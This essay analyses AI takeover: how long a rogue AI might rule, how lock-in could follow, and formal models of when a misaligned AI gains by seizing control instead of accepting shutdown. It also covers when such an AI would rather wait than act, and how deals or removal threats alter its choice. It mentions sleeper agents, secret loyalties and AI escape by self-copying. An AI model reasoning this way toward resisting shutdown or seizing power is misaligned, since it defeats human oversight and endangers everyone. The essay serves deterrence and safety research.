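The rogue AI's successor could also be an AI. People might defeat the rogue AI with a second one, like the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer considers, and then rely on that AI to keep them safe. If it was misaligned, the first takeover could lead directly to another. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI could be secretly loyal to one person, such as the head of the company that built it, and could design the same loyalty into the next generation of AI systems. Researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them.

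### Whether a human heir would be better

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. In it, Tom Davidson tentatively argues that a human dictator could be worse than a misaligned AI, although many people would prefer the human. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor them much more closely. He also thinks people who seize power are likely to be worse than average. They may be narcissistic or psychopathic, and may hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks is less likely for an AI. He expects human rulers to make more disastrous mistakes too, unless they follow advice from AI.

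Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. If an AI seizes power, its training has at least partly failed. AI values are also harder to predict than human ones, so an AI that seizes power might have worse values than a human who does, even if AI systems are better on average. Future systems may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and might then use the future for something people would consider almost worthless. But a human ruler might behave better once nobody could threaten his position.

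He compares a human and an AI that each chose to seize power. Someone who inherited the AI's weapons after leading a resistance would not necessarily have plotted a coup in ordinary times. But if several factions fought over those weapons, the most ruthless might win. Removing the AI could then leave people worse off, particularly if the new ruler could stay in power much longer than the AI had.

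### How an heir could stay in power indefinitely

Past dictators could not achieve lock-in, a state of affairs so hard to reverse that it lasts indefinitely. In a post on Cold Takes, the writer Holden Karnofsky observes that every powerful person eventually dies, and that a lot changes when power passes to children or allies. Advanced AI might remove this limit, which could make lock-in possible.

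Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It could take four steps:

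1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI control over the police and military, and have it stop anyone from building armed robots or AI systems that would not obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. Restart an original copy from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

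MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. He adds that a dictator might live indefinitely through medical advances, or train an AI to imitate him and put copies of it in every important post. Rulers might also choose the values of the AI systems that would eventually make up most of the population. These citizens could never want to rebel, so rulers would not need to spy on them.

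A government would not need all of this at the start. If it was likely to keep power for 10 years, it could use that time to make another 20 years likely, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. A government with a 10% risk in each period has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

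The argument assumes that AI systems reliably keep the goals their makers gave them and that no outsider can interfere. Davidson and colleagues note that other countries could prevent lock-in if the coup leaders controlled only one state, unless those countries had signed an unbreakable treaty of non-interference. A temporary AI takeover would be some evidence that lock-in is difficult, since the AI would have had good reason to entrench itself and failed. But a human successor could learn from the AI's mistakes and might face much weaker rivals.

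### Emergency powers after the emergency

Governments can keep extraordinary powers for a long time without help from AI. To defeat a rogue AI, they might rule by decree, ban gatherings, hold suspects without trial and take control of every large computer. Someone would have to declare the danger over, which would be hard if hidden copies of the AI might remain. Leaders could also write the emergency powers into ordinary law, so that they stayed in force after the emergency officially ended.

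Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. Emergencies may not cause all of this erosion. Lührmann and Rooney compare them to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Governments do not always obey constitutional limits on declaring emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115, about one in seven, as unlawful.

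Failed coups offer a closer parallel, because someone tries to seize the state and loses. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) tracked the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships between 1966 and 2016. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet compared with years without a coup attempt, or two to three more ministers in a cabinet of 25. Ministers in powerful posts such as defence were most likely to be replaced, especially if they were new to the job or did not belong to the dictator's party. Bokobza and colleagues explain that a failed coup frightens a dictator but also strengthens him for a time, because it exposes and weakens his enemies.

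*Deterring threats and settling scores* (2020) finds that between 1980 and 2015, governments committed more abuses against the wider public, such as killing, torture and political imprisonment, after both successful and failed coups. The retaliation lasted longer after failed ones. A ruler can also use a failed coup to reorganize the state and strengthen his own power. A coup nearly removed Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone in March 1971. Within about a month, he had purged his opponents, made himself executive president and started creating an armed force to counterbalance the army. He stayed in power until 1985.

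### Turkey after July 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The attempt failed that night, and the official death toll was 253. *How the 2016 coup attempt changed Turkey for good* (Ünveren and Solaker, 2026) describes what followed. Parliament approved a three-month state of emergency and extended it seven times, for a total of two years. The government dismissed more than 125,000 civil servants and members of the armed forces, and closed 2,761 institutions, including schools, charities and media outlets. Courts gave 4,130 people life sentences. By 2025, the authorities had detained or arrested about 390,000 people on suspicion of links to the Gülen movement, a religious network that the government blamed for the coup attempt and that denied involvement.

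Counts of the dismissals differ. UN News' *Turkey’s 18-month state of emergency has led to profound human rights violations* puts the number at 152,000 civil servants in the first 18 months, and reports the UN's view that the government seemed to be using its powers to stifle criticism. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the OHCHR Turkey Report published on 20 March 2018* (2018) rejected the UN's findings on the grounds that they ignored severe terrorist threats and the effects of the coup attempt.

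Turkey's state of emergency ended in July 2018, but many of the powers remained. In April 2017, during the emergency, voters had approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and greatly strengthened the president. Human Rights Watch (2018) said these changes permanently gave the presidency many powers equivalent to emergency ones. Reuters' *Turkish parliament passes security law to replace emergency rule* (2018) describes a further three-year law that let local governors ban public gatherings and let the authorities hold suspects for longer. The emergency decrees had also made thousands of changes to ordinary laws, and the Turkish human rights association İHD warned that virtually all were permanent.

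The coup attempt does not explain all of this, because Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years. The opposition could also still win elections, as it did in the Istanbul and Ankara mayoral races in 2019 and 2024, although the mayor of Istanbul, Erdoğan's main rival, has since faced prosecution. The coup attempt lasted one night, and Turkey still has the presidential system ten years later.

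A failed AI takeover might strengthen rulers less than a failed coup does. A dictator learns from a failed coup which of his colleagues are disloyal, but he might learn nothing about them from an AI's attempt. Dictators seem to gain less power after assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil wars than after failed coups. But an AI would probably need human helpers, and a government could accuse its opponents of having helped it.

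### Machines that keep working

Some of what the AI built might keep working without orders. Mines and unexploded bombs still kill people in Cambodia and Laos, decades after the wars there. An AI could leave much more capable weapons, such as drones that guard an area, recharge from solar panels and attack anyone who enters. Software could go on paying human contractors who did not know who they worked for.

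Without maintenance, the AI's drones would eventually break down, and a dormant copy of the AI would last only as long as its disk, which might be years or decades. But a copy that could reach other working computers could move to another before its own failed, and automated factories could replace broken drones. The AI's work could then continue for as long as these systems had energy and materials and nobody stopped them.

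The AI could also have altered the tools people would need to recover. If it had designed newer AI models, or written the code that trained them, people might restart one of these models, believing it harmless, and bring back the old AI's goals without using any copy of the old AI. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could survive this way too. To be safe, people might have to discard every AI system built during the AI's rule, and perhaps much ordinary software.

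If people destroyed the central model but the surviving machines could still prevent them from governing themselves, the takeover would not have ended.

### Changes that nobody can undo

A short period of violence can have permanent effects even without modern technology. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. An AI could similarly destroy a religion, a language or a political movement by killing its followers or speakers and erasing its records.

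A takeover would also damage some countries more than others, giving the least damaged an advantage. Such advantages usually fade. After the Second World War, the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, but its share fell as other countries rebuilt. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make a lead grow instead. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI, a country that is slightly ahead could soon become far more powerful than all the others. The country that happened to suffer least in the takeover might then decide how everyone lived.

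Even a brief period of AI rule could matter more if technology advanced rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, three years of AI rule would include thirty years' worth of inventions, and the AI would decide how to use them.

In the most extreme case, the AI could send machines into space before it fell. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours. A short-lived AI could not collect nearly that much, since the Sun produces more energy in one second than humanity now uses in several hundred thousand years. But a handful of spacecraft would need far less, and people might be unable to catch them. If the machines could build and defend an industrial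 base around another star, people might never control that star system, even if they regained the Earth.

People's reaction to the takeover could also have lasting effects. They might ban powerful computers forever, which would make another AI takeover less likely, but they would give up the medicines and other benefits that safe AI might have brought.

A common objection is that nearly all such effects fade over long periods, because societies never stop changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, yet it always settles in one slot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it could turn out in the long run has become much smaller, even if it goes on changing. An AI that lost power could therefore have locked something in without leaving any institution behind.

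Forethought treats lasting effects as uncertain. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, leaving most of it open. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. People who overthrew an AI might therefore still have many chances to improve the world it left them.

### When people have reversed the damage

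Within a few years of the Second World War, stable democracies had replaced the defeated dictatorships in Japan and western Germany. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, warns against treating these cases as typical. He examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that more failed than succeeded. He attributes the results in Germany and Japan to unusual geopolitical circumstances, above all the Soviet threat, which gave people a reason to accept occupiers who could protect them. He also finds that occupations generally need a long time to succeed, but that long occupations tend to provoke nationalist resistance.

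*Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* argues that admirers of the two occupations often overlook their early period, when the United States also relied on the threat of violence to deter resistance.

Both countries had earlier institutions to build on. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. Many people who had worked in a democracy were still alive after twelve years of Nazi rule, but hardly any would be after sixty years of AI rule.

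East Germany shows how much depends on who takes over after a regime falls. Like West Germany, it had lived under the Nazis and been defeated in the war, but its Soviet occupiers set up another dictatorship, which lasted forty years.

Countries have also ended emergency rule without occupiers. In June 1975, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. She called an election in 1977, lost, and left office. The new government amended the constitution to make a similar emergency harder to declare. India could do this because it still had opposition parties, a working election system and a leader who accepted defeat.

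All of these advantages might be missing after a worldwide AI takeover. No undamaged democracy would be left to help the others, and whoever took power next, with machines that obeyed them, would have little reason to hold an election. The prospects would be better after a contested takeover, because some countries would have kept their own governments. Fear that the AI might return could encourage countries to work together, as fear of the Soviet Union did, but it could also give leaders a reason to keep emergency powers.

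### Which effects need advanced AI to last

| What remains | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited surveillance and weapons | Could support a dictatorship for decades, but the ruler would need human supporters and would eventually die | Could support one indefinitely, if the AI stayed loyal and no rival interfered |
| Emergency powers | Could last for decades as ordinary law | Leaders could enforce them with far fewer people |
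| Copies and self-running machines | Simple weapons would work until they wore out | Copies could move between computers and rebuild what was lost |
| Changes in values and the balance of power | The destruction of a people or culture would be permanent, but economic advantages would usually fade | One country's lead could become permanent dominance |

The victors could reduce several of these dangers by destroying all advanced AI. A would-be dictator would lose the best tool for permanent rule, and surviving copies of the old AI would have fewer machines to use. But to enforce a worldwide ban, governments might have to monitor every large computer for as long as the danger lasted, which would itself be an emergency power with no end date. If they used AI for this, they would need fewer inspectors but would keep the technology they were trying to eliminate.

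They could instead divide control of the remaining systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. After a takeover, different countries could each hold part of the AI's machinery and inspect the parts held by the others. They would probably have to agree on this before the AI lost power, because whoever controlled the machinery afterwards would have little reason to share it.

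## How expected tenure changes the case for attempting takeover

An AI that knew of plans to overthrow it after a takeover and share out its machinery would expect a shorter time in power. It would then have less to gain from seizing control and might do better to keep working for people. But if people were about to switch it off anyway, even a few years in power could be attractive.

### If an AI could keep power for ever

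Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares two choices for a misaligned AI. It can comply, which means working under human control until people shut it down, or it can seize control immediately. The comparison uses four quantities:

- *r* is the reward the AI gets in each period, measured by its own goals.
- *p* is the shutdown risk, the chance in each period that people switch the AI off for good.
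- γ is the AI's discount factor, which works like δ in Thompson's model.
- *C* is what seizing control costs the AI, such as computers it loses in the fight.

A compliant AI collects *r* now. It collects *r* again in the next period only if people have not shut it down, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, and it values that later reward at γ times as much. The same two reductions apply again in every period after that, so the total is

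V(comply) = *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

An AI that seizes control pays *C* and earns nothing in the first period. It then collects *r* in every later period, with no risk of shutdown:

V(seize) = −*C* + γ*r*/(1 − γ).

In Saklakov's main example, the reward per period (*r*) and the penalty for fighting (*C*) are both 1, the discount factor (γ) is 0.99 and the shutdown risk (*p*) is 1%. Complying is worth about 50.25 and seizing control is worth 98, so the AI gains about 47.8 by rebelling. It would still gain if the penalty equaled 48 periods of reward. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10%, would accept a penalty of only about 3.7 periods of reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, an AI would not rebel even with no penalty and a 50% shutdown risk, because it would have to give up this period's reward for later ones that it heavily discounts.

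Saklakov also argues, from earlier theorems about power-seeking, that almost every misaligned AI would gain by removing the threat of shutdown. But by his own figures, several of the AIs in his examples do better by complying.

The AI's reward per period is the same whether or not it rules, so it gains from a takeover only by escaping the risk of shutdown. If people raised that risk from 1% to 10% in the main example, the gain would grow from 47.8 to 88.8. Switching AI systems off more readily could therefore give a misaligned system a stronger reason to rebel.

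Saklakov next models how people would respond as a game in which they either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He claims that peace can be stable only if the AI's gain from seizing control is negative. If the gain is zero or more, the AI loses nothing by betraying people who trust it. People who know this will try to shut it down, and an AI that foresees their attempt has no reason to cooperate. If the gain is negative, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because each side might still attack if it expected the other to.

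This argument works only if people know the AI's gain, and Saklakov warns that calculating it for a complex AI may be impractical. He treats gains of less than 5% as insignificant, partly to allow for errors in the estimate. His claim also depends on a takeover being so bad for people, and so certain to succeed, that they would never risk one. If most attempts failed harmlessly, people might accept the danger to keep the benefits of running the AI.

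For simplicity, Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds and that the AI then rules forever, so the analysis does not cover failed attempts or temporary takeovers.

### Adding the risks of failure and removal

A small extension of Saklakov's formula, which does not appear in his paper, drops both assumptions:

V(seize) = −*C* + *s*γ*R*/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

Here *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *R* is the AI's reward for each period it rules. An AI that succeeds receives *R* in the next period, then has a probability *q* of being removed before each later period, so it rules for 1/*q* periods on average. An AI that fails receives nothing further, and neither does one that people shut down.

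Suppose first that the AI is certain to win and gets the same reward from ruling as from complying, so *s* and *R* are both 1, and that the other numbers match Saklakov's main example. If *q* is 0.01, the AI rules for 100 periods on average, yet seizing control is worth about 1.5 less than complying. Saklakov's gain of 47.8 disappears because the AI has exchanged a 1% risk of shutdown for a 1% risk of overthrow, and it also loses value from the fight and a period's delay. But the AI's loss is only about 3% of the value of complying, so people could not be very confident that it would stay loyal.

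Now suppose that each period of ruling is worth five times as much to the AI as a period of complying, and that the risk of removal is 5% per period, which gives a mean tenure of 20 periods. Winning is then worth about 83.2, before subtracting the loss of 1 from the fight. Attempting takeover is better than complying if 83.2*s* − 1 is more than 50.25, which requires a chance of success, *s*, above about 62%.

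The table shows the lowest chance of success at which an attempt would pay for different tenures and rewards.

| Mean tenure | Ruling pays the same as complying | Ruling pays 5 times as much | Ruling pays 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 periods | Never pays | 21% | 5% |
| 20 periods | Never pays | 62% | 15% |
| 10 periods | Never pays | Never pays | 28% |
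| 5 periods | Never pays | Never pays | 54% |
| 2 periods | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

A short expected tenure can therefore strongly deter an AI from attempting takeover, but not if the AI would gain much more per period in power than by complying. Nobody knows how much more it would gain. An AI under human control might spend nearly all its time on other people's tasks, while an AI in power could use the world's computers for its own goals. But an AI in power that expected a revolt would have to spend some of its resources guarding against it.

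A short time in power can also be worthwhile if compliance is even less secure. Developers often replace their models within a year or two, and an AI might not care whether its successor did well. Suppose the shutdown risk is 20% per period, so the AI can expect to run for only about five periods if it complies. Complying is worth 4.8. Even if each period of ruling were worth no more than a period of complying, attempting a takeover with a mean tenure of 20 periods would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 35%.

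The timing of the removal risk matters as well as its average size. Consider an AI that has a 50% chance of losing power after its first period but faces no further risk if it survives. If ruling is worth five times as much to this AI as complying, a successful takeover is worth about 250. With the same 50% risk in every period, it would be worth less than 10. An AI that expected to entrench itself quickly might therefore accept a very high risk at the start. To deter it, people would have to convince it that they could keep threatening its rule for a long time.

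The threat of removal affects patient AI systems most. Cutting an AI's tenure from unlimited to 20 periods reduces the value of ruling by 83% if its discount factor is 0.99, but by only 5% if its discount factor is 0.5. This is fairly good news, because patient AI systems have the most to gain from permanent power.

### What the AI wants and when it wants it

These sums treat an AI's goals as a stream of identical rewards. Real goals may have deadlines, or may need very little power. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI would behave well during training to gain power later. He gives the example of an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but could not escape or take over for at least a year. It has no reason to plan a takeover, because any coins it gained would come too late.

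In a later essay, Carlsmith makes this a general condition. An AI must care about a period long enough to gain power and then use it for its goals. He thinks many useful tasks need only a short horizon, but some, such as helping a company grow over five years, need a longer one. An AI could also acquire a very long horizon by accident. For example, developers might train it to avoid harm, and it might take this to include harm in the distant future.

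An AI's time horizon limits how much of its tenure matters to it. Suppose an AI cares only about the next two years and needs eighteen months to take control. Only its first six months in power count, so a threat to overthrow it after a year in power would not deter it. People would have to threaten to remove it within weeks or months of its takeover.

Carlsmith also considers how much power an AI would get for its own goals. He imagines a second-tier AI company's model that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. If it took part, it would compete for control with many AI systems that have different goals, and it might end up with a small share or nothing. In the extended formula, a tenth of the power might mean a tenth of the reward *R*. The possibility that the other AI systems would overthrow it would also raise *q*. An AI in this position has less reason to rebel than one that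 expects to rule alone, even if humans have no chance of regaining control.

Some AI systems might be content to escape without taking over. Carlsmith mentions an AI that could copy itself out of its developer's control and roam the internet while humans still ran the world. If it expected people to overthrow any AI government quickly, it might prefer hiding to ruling. Preparations that deter takeovers might then do little to prevent escapes, which could also cause serious harm.

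Whether an AI rebels depends on four judgements in Carlsmith's later framework:

- how good its best option is if it doesn't rebel
- how much it values the power it would win
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win
- how much it dislikes failing

He compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but success would mean living on the run under a false identity. She might decline because she likes her job, objects to stealing or fears prison. She might also decide that $10 million is worth much less to a fugitive. An AI that expected people to keep fighting it would have a similar reason to value power less.

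The extended formula leaves out one of these judgements because it treats a failed attempt as no worse than an ordinary shutdown. Failure could be much worse if people deleted every copy of the AI, retrained its successors to oppose its goals, or destroyed something it had built. If the AI considered this as bad as losing 20 periods of reward, it would need a 69% chance of success in the earlier example, instead of 62%. An AI that cared only about its own operation might see little difference, since it would stop running either way.

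### Goals that a short rule could achieve for good

The prospect of a short tenure is a weak deterrent if the AI can achieve what it wants before it loses power and people cannot undo the result. For example, it might want to destroy something, release a self-spreading organism, launch a spacecraft or pass its goals on to later AI models.

Suppose a goal is worth 1,000 periods of ordinary reward to the AI and takes one period in power to achieve. With the other numbers from Saklakov's main example, a takeover attempt is worthwhile for the AI if its chance of success is above about 5%, even if people are certain to overthrow the AI immediately afterwards. If the goal takes three periods and the risk of removal after each period is 50%, the AI has a one-in-four chance of lasting long enough, but it would still make the attempt if the chance of success were above about 21%. To deter it, people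 would have to stop it from winning, remove it before it finished, or make its work reversible.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that makes this exception clearer. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give them a wider range of probabilities. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An AI that will fall in five years does not have absolute power, because it can't achieve anything that takes fifty years or needs constant upkeep. But it could have nearly absolute power over outcomes that it can complete within five years and that nobody can reverse.

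An AI with ambitious goals can have reason to attempt a takeover even if it expects to rule only briefly. Carlsmith describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each additional one equally. It could make perhaps a dozen during training before its developers caught and modified it, or it could wait for a slim chance to take over and make 10^70, and it might well choose to wait. It could not make anything like 10^70 paperclips during a short rule, but one month of the world's steel production would be enough for more than a hundred trillion, at about a gram each. If the only alternative was a dozen, an attempt with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of success would still be worthwhile by the AI's own standard.

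A modest goal is reassuring only if the AI can achieve it without rebelling. For example, an AI might want only to make at least one paperclip. If it can make a dozen while complying, a takeover would let it do little more than make spares and check its work, which would hardly justify the risks. But if its developers never let it make any, a single day in power could be enough to achieve its goal.

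If an AI wants something harmless that takes little time or money, people could reduce the danger of a takeover attempt by providing it in return for cooperation. They could not do this if the goal was itself a catastrophe, or if they didn't know what the AI wanted. An AI might hide its goal if it expected a hostile response.

Tarsney distinguishes easy-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly ideal, from hard-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly worthless. The first kind mainly wants enough power to prevent the few outcomes it considers terrible, while the second wants to bring about the rare ones it values. An easy-to-please AI might seize power briefly to prevent something specific, such as its own retraining, but it would otherwise have little reason to take the risk. A hard-to-please AI would have less to lose by trying, so a threat to overthrow it later would deter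 it less.

### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting takeover concerns an AI so powerful that it could win easily and by many routes. Such an AI could ignore the dangers of a failed attempt because it would have little chance of failing. It could also choose a route that avoided anything it was reluctant to do, such as lying or killing. It would then attempt a takeover if ruling were even slightly better than its best alternative.

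In the extended formula, an easy takeover means that *s* is close to 1 and *C* is close to zero, so the risk of later removal is the only deterrent left. That risk could still deter an AI that got no more from a period of ruling than from a period of complying, because such an AI would rebel only if its removal risk was lower than its shutdown risk. But an AI that could easily overpower the world would probably find it easy to stay in power too, so people would usually lose both deterrents.

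However, an AI might win by surprise, or by deceiving a few officials, and have no good way to govern billions of people who wanted it gone. It might also depend on human engineers who could stop maintaining its computers. In such cases, preparing for a long resistance could deter an AI even if nobody could prevent its initial success.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not certain, that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone, especially if AI capabilities improved very quickly. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and could help with security and monitoring or help overthrow an AI that did seize control. But these systems might be misaligned themselves, and could join the rebellion or start their own. So one AI might rule only briefly, and humans might still never regain control.

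Tarsney reaches the related conclusion that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that try to maximise the expected value of their goals, unless their other prospects were very good or seeking power had very serious downsides. His theory predicts much less about a world with many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot control everything and anyone who seeks power takes large risks. He does not calculate how often an AI would attempt takeover if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

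### Whether compromise pays better than war

Under human control, an AI might have better options than obeying orders until someone switches it off. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems could own property, sell their work and use the income for their own goals. An AI considering a takeover would then have to compare it with getting rich peacefully.

Barnett argues mainly that war uses up resources both sides could put to better use, and that even a strong side might lose. He accepts that a very powerful AI could defeat humans easily, but argues that it would also gain less by doing so, since weak humans would be little threat to it. An easy takeover may therefore not be worth attempting. Barnett adds that people with different values rarely try to overthrow one another, although on a simple view of power-seeking they should do so all the time. He has still put the chance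 of a catastrophic violent takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

The extended formula shows how much compromise could matter. In the example with a mean tenure of 20 periods, the AI rebels if its chance of success is above 62%. If a better deal doubled its reward from complying, complying would be worth about 100.5 and winning would still be worth 83.2, so the AI would not rebel even if it was certain to succeed. With the same deal, an AI that expected to rule forever would rebel at any chance of success above about 21%. A generous deal combined with a credible threat of removal therefore deters an AI much better than either does alone.

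People could achieve nearly the same effect by promising never to shut the AI down. If the shutdown risk were zero and the reward stayed at its original level, complying would be worth 100. But people would give up one of their main protections against an AI that later proved dangerous, and they could not be sure that it would remain satisfied with the bargain.

One objection is that an AI might lose much less from war than a human state would. *AGI and war* replies to a similar argument by the economist Garett Jones, who points out that powerful people and countries today usually trade with weaker ones instead of destroying them. It argues that human labour currently receives most of the value of production, so killing people destroys the most valuable part of the economy. An AI that could do the same work would no longer need workers, so it could win a war and keep most of what it wanted,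 such as land, energy and machines.

Barnett's argument is stronger if the AI expects to be removed from power, because a victor would then have less time to make up for what the war destroyed. Others object that losing fifty years of industrial growth in a war would hardly matter to an AI that could go on to use the resources of the whole solar system. This objection assumes that the AI keeps power for a very long time. An AI that expected to fall after twenty years would expect to lose everything before it had finished rebuilding.

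Trust may be the hardest problem. If AI systems became extremely rich but had no say in politics, governments could tax away their property, and AI systems that expected this would have less reason to cooperate. People would have a similar fear about AI systems that kept growing stronger, since humans who mostly consumed and produced little could become an easy target, much as landlords did after communist revolutions. Goldstein notes that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms if the existing ones satisfy it, for example because it benefits from trade. Trade might therefore help keep the peace as long as each side remained useful to the other.

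Humans might also be a greater threat than their own strength suggests, because they could build new AI systems with different goals. An AI could decide to disarm people for that reason even if it considered them otherwise harmless and found their work useful. Barnett would reply that the AI could seek limits on dangerous research through law or negotiation, which might take fewer resources than war. But it would have to trust people to obey those limits.

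Barnett's argument is strongest if many AI systems have roughly equal power and a stake in the same laws. None of them could expect to rule alone, and any that tried would be opposed by the others as well as by humans. The argument is weaker if most AI systems share a grievance, because they could do better by rebelling together. It is weakest for an AI that wants something no compromise would allow, such as the removal of all humans.

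### Fewer attempts, but a worse ruler

Limiting how long any AI can hold power could prevent some takeovers and make others worse. An AI that expects to lose power soon has less reason to attempt a takeover, but if it succeeds anyway, it may strip the world of resources instead of taxing people over time.

Suppose that without any preparation, an AI has a 10% chance of taking over and would kill 400 million people if it did, for an expected 40 million deaths. Suppose also that plans for a rapid overthrow would halve the chance of a takeover to 5%, but an AI that took over anyway would kill 1 billion people. Expected deaths would then rise to 50 million. In this invented example, the plans save lives on average only if they less than double the death toll of a successful takeover.

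This comparison leaves out whatever humanity would lose under permanent AI rule. Readers who care a lot about future generations could prefer the plans even if the plans increased expected deaths today, because an AI that people can overthrow is less likely to control the future permanently.

People could avoid part of the trade-off by making an AI less likely to win. In the example with a 20-period tenure, halving the AI's chance of success halves its expected gain from an attempt. Doubling its removal risk cuts the value of winning by about 45%, which has almost the same effect on its decision. But a greater risk of overthrow also gives a successful AI a reason to plunder, which better defences against the initial seizure don't. If both take the same resources, the defences are usually the better choice, provided failed attempts do not kill too many people.

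Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. If people keep their plans for resistance secret, the AI may expect a long rule, attempt a takeover and discover the danger only once it is in power. The plans would then have failed to deter the attempt but would still give the AI a reason to take everything quickly. If people announce their plans, the AI has more reason to hesitate but can also prepare to defeat them. People might do best to show that they could survive and resist, for example by demonstrating backup systems, while hiding the details an AI would need to disable those systems.

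Making an AI more averse to risk might discourage takeover attempts without shortening its rule if it succeeded. Suppose an AI can get 50 units of reward for certain by complying, or attempt a takeover that yields 83 units if it succeeds and none if it fails. An AI that maximises its average reward will attempt the takeover if its chance of success is above about 60%. An AI that values rewards by their square root, and so cares less about each additional unit, will need about 78%. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training with twelve versions of a written constitution designed to make AI systems avoid risks, partly so that people could strike bargains with them. The training also made the systems favour earlier rewards, so Thompson's warning about short-sighted AI would apply to any of them that took power. The paper warns developers not to rely on such training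 for safety until they understand these side effects.

A promise to store a defeated AI if it had ruled mildly would also have mixed effects, because it would make a takeover more attractive. In the 20-period example, a promise worth 30 to the AI when it falls from power would lower the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt from 62% to about 47%. If people made the same promise to AI systems that accept shutdown without a fight, the required chance would rise again to about 61%. People therefore have good reason to treat an AI that accepts shutdown at least as well as one they had to overthrow.

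## When an AI would act too early, and how much harm it would do

An AI that would gain from a takeover must also decide when to attempt one. Saklakov's model compares two options, complying and seizing control immediately, but an AI could also comply for now and try later, when it had more computing power or influence. The risk of waiting is that people might replace the AI before it was ready.

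### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability *s*₁ and a later one with probability *s*₂. Let *k* be the chance that people replace the AI in the meantime. An AI that waits wins only if it escapes replacement and then succeeds, which has a probability of (1 − *k*)*s*₂. If failure costs nothing extra and complying brings no reward, acting now is better when

*s*₁ > (1 − *k*)*s*₂.

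Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance later. If the AI has a 50% risk of being replaced before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance of winning, so it waits. If the risk is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it acts now, even though it has a 90% chance of failing. The AI acts now if the risk of replacement is above about 83%.

| Chance of replacement, *k* | AI's choice | Chance of an attempt | Chance of a takeover | Chance of a failed attempt |
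|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wait | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | Wait | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% | Wait | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | Act now | 100% | 10% | 90% |

Replacing AI systems more often therefore makes a takeover less likely, but only up to a point. Once the AI prefers to act now, a higher risk of replacement doesn't change the chance of a takeover, and failed attempts become much more common. To lower the remaining 10% chance of a takeover, people would have to make an immediate attempt harder. They could also replace the AI without warning. If it believed its risk of replacement was 50% when it was really 90%, it would wait, and would take over only 6% of the time. But AI systems that learned of this policy would expect replacement at any moment.

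Attempts with poor odds can add up. If ten AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

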